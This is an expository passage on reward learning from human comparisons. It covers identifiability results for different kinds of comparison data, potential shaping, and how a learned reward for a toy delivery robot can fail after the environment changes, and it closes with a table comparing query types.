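Several reward functions may fit a judge's answers, even if the number of answers is unlimited. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible for different kinds of data. They assume a known discount below 1 and a judge who compares returns, with either no noise or Bradley–Terry noise of a known strength.

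One kind of ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states where the run has ended, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's number. The delivery robot's two earlier reward functions, one mostly rewarding results and the other mostly rewarding setting off, differ in this way, with γ = 1. The second has Φ = 10 for a robot on its way, which moves 10 points from the end of each run to the beginning.

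True shaping would also subtract 10 points when the robot turned back to the depot, so the robot couldn't gain points by going back and forth. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, because it changes the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount.

| What the judge compares | What unlimited answers leave open |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
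| Complete runs, with Bradley–Terry noise | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and the rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Lotteries over complete runs, without noise | The same, and the unit of reward |
| Complete runs, without noise | At least as much as for lotteries, and possibly more |
| Clips of any length, without noise | The unit of reward and the rewards for impossible steps. In some environments, everything except the order and signs of the step rewards |

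A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because her error rate shows how far apart two runs are, while perfect answers give only their order. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect answers about every pair of results can therefore leave the best policy undetermined. Comparisons of lotteries would determine it.

Learning from people's mistakes requires knowing exactly how the mistakes depend on the scores. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent and A to C 90.3 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures with scores of 0.847 for A, 0 for B and −1.386 for C. A curve made of straight lines also fits them, with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61 per cent chance of A and a 39 per cent chance of C is worth −0.024 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which makes it worse than B, but 0.005 on the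 other scale, which makes it better. (The paper swaps the gamble's two probabilities, which would make B better on both scales.) Choosing wrongly would lose very little here, but more comparisons among the three options wouldn't show which choice is right.

The result for noisy clips also holds only if the judge adds up just the rewards inside each clip, and the van experiments give reason to doubt that judges do this.

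### After the environment changes

Shaping stays harmless when the transition probabilities change, as long as the discount doesn't. The rewards for steps that no run could reach are more dangerous. If a new gate opens a path that was closed to the robot, the old answers don't constrain the rewards the learner infers for that path.

Judgements that average over outcomes can also hide errors in the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state, so a learner can shift reward between possible next states without changing the average. Suppose it wrongly subtracts 1 point when the bridge from West leads straight to the customer and adds 9 when it leads to the marsh. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these errors cancel, and the bridge keeps its value of 9.4. If a flood raises the chance of the marsh to 0.4, the errors add 3 points on average. The bridge then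 seems to be worth 10.6 instead of 7.6, so the robot takes it even though the road, worth 8, is better.

Comparisons of recorded runs would expose the error, because the judge sees which runs end up in the marsh, but answers about which action is better at West would not expose it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem affects all data that can be computed from the long-term values of actions, including expert demonstrations. Wherever the transition probabilities change, we can choose any average rewards for the actions and find a reward function that produces them and still fits the old data.

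A ranking of prospects is vulnerable too, because a prospect's value averages over chance. Pitis's rewards depend only on the state and action, which formally removes the ambiguity, but the average may still go out of date. Suppose falling into the marsh causes 5 points of damage on the way in. The reward for taking the bridge from West then includes an average loss of 0.5 points. After the flood it should include a loss of 2, which can't be calculated from the old reward alone. The designer can avoid this problem by making the fall a separate state.

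In return, comparing prospects can recover utilities that comparing complete runs can't. For example, comparisons of runs from the depots can't show whether a robot in the marsh that will call for help is better placed than one at East that will take the road, because shaping can change the marsh's value by any amount without affecting those comparisons. A judge of prospects can compare the two robots' situations directly. If she satisfies Pitis's axioms, her preferences over lotteries of prospects determine every utility except for the zero point and unit. They also determine the discount for each step after which the choice of plan still matters. Moving the zero point by b changes each reward by b·(1 − γ(s,a)) but doesn't change any preference.

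### The costs side by side

All numbers in the table are for the small environment. A dash means the result doesn't appear in any of the papers discussed above on how many comparisons are needed and which rewards can be recovered. Those papers don't study prospects, so a dash in the prospects row isn't evidence that no bound exists.

| Object | Burden on the judge | Number of comparisons | Information recovered | Assumptions |
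|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectory | Watch two whole runs | About 1.5 million without structure. With known features, average regret falls like 1/√T | Step rewards, except for shaping and unreachable steps. Less without noise | Additive rewards for step rewards, and a known noise curve |
| Segment | Watch two clips | About H²·S²·A²/(α²·ε²) for single steps. For longer clips, — | All rewards for possible steps, with Bradley–Terry noise | The judge counts only what is in the clip |
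| Policy | Read two rules, or watch runs of both | About 190,000 for all win rates among 32 policies, with little reuse | Win rates, but not the size of a loss. Skalse and colleagues leave the rewards behind a full ranking to future work | Fixed distribution of starting states |
| Action in a state | Foresee what each action leads to | 5 reliable long-term answers, one per state. With short-term answers, average regret falls like 1/T^(1/3) | The best action in each state, which many reward functions share | A stated policy for later steps, or Borda scores for short-term answers |
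| State | Foresee what follows from each state | At least 7 reliable answers. With noise, — | An order of states. For rewards, — | A stated policy |
| Prospect | Understand two plans, or watch many runs of each | At least 946 without structure, for stationary policies only. With Pitis's axioms or noise, — | Rewards and discounts, except for the zero point and unit of utility, if she also compares lotteries | Pitis's axioms and known transitions |
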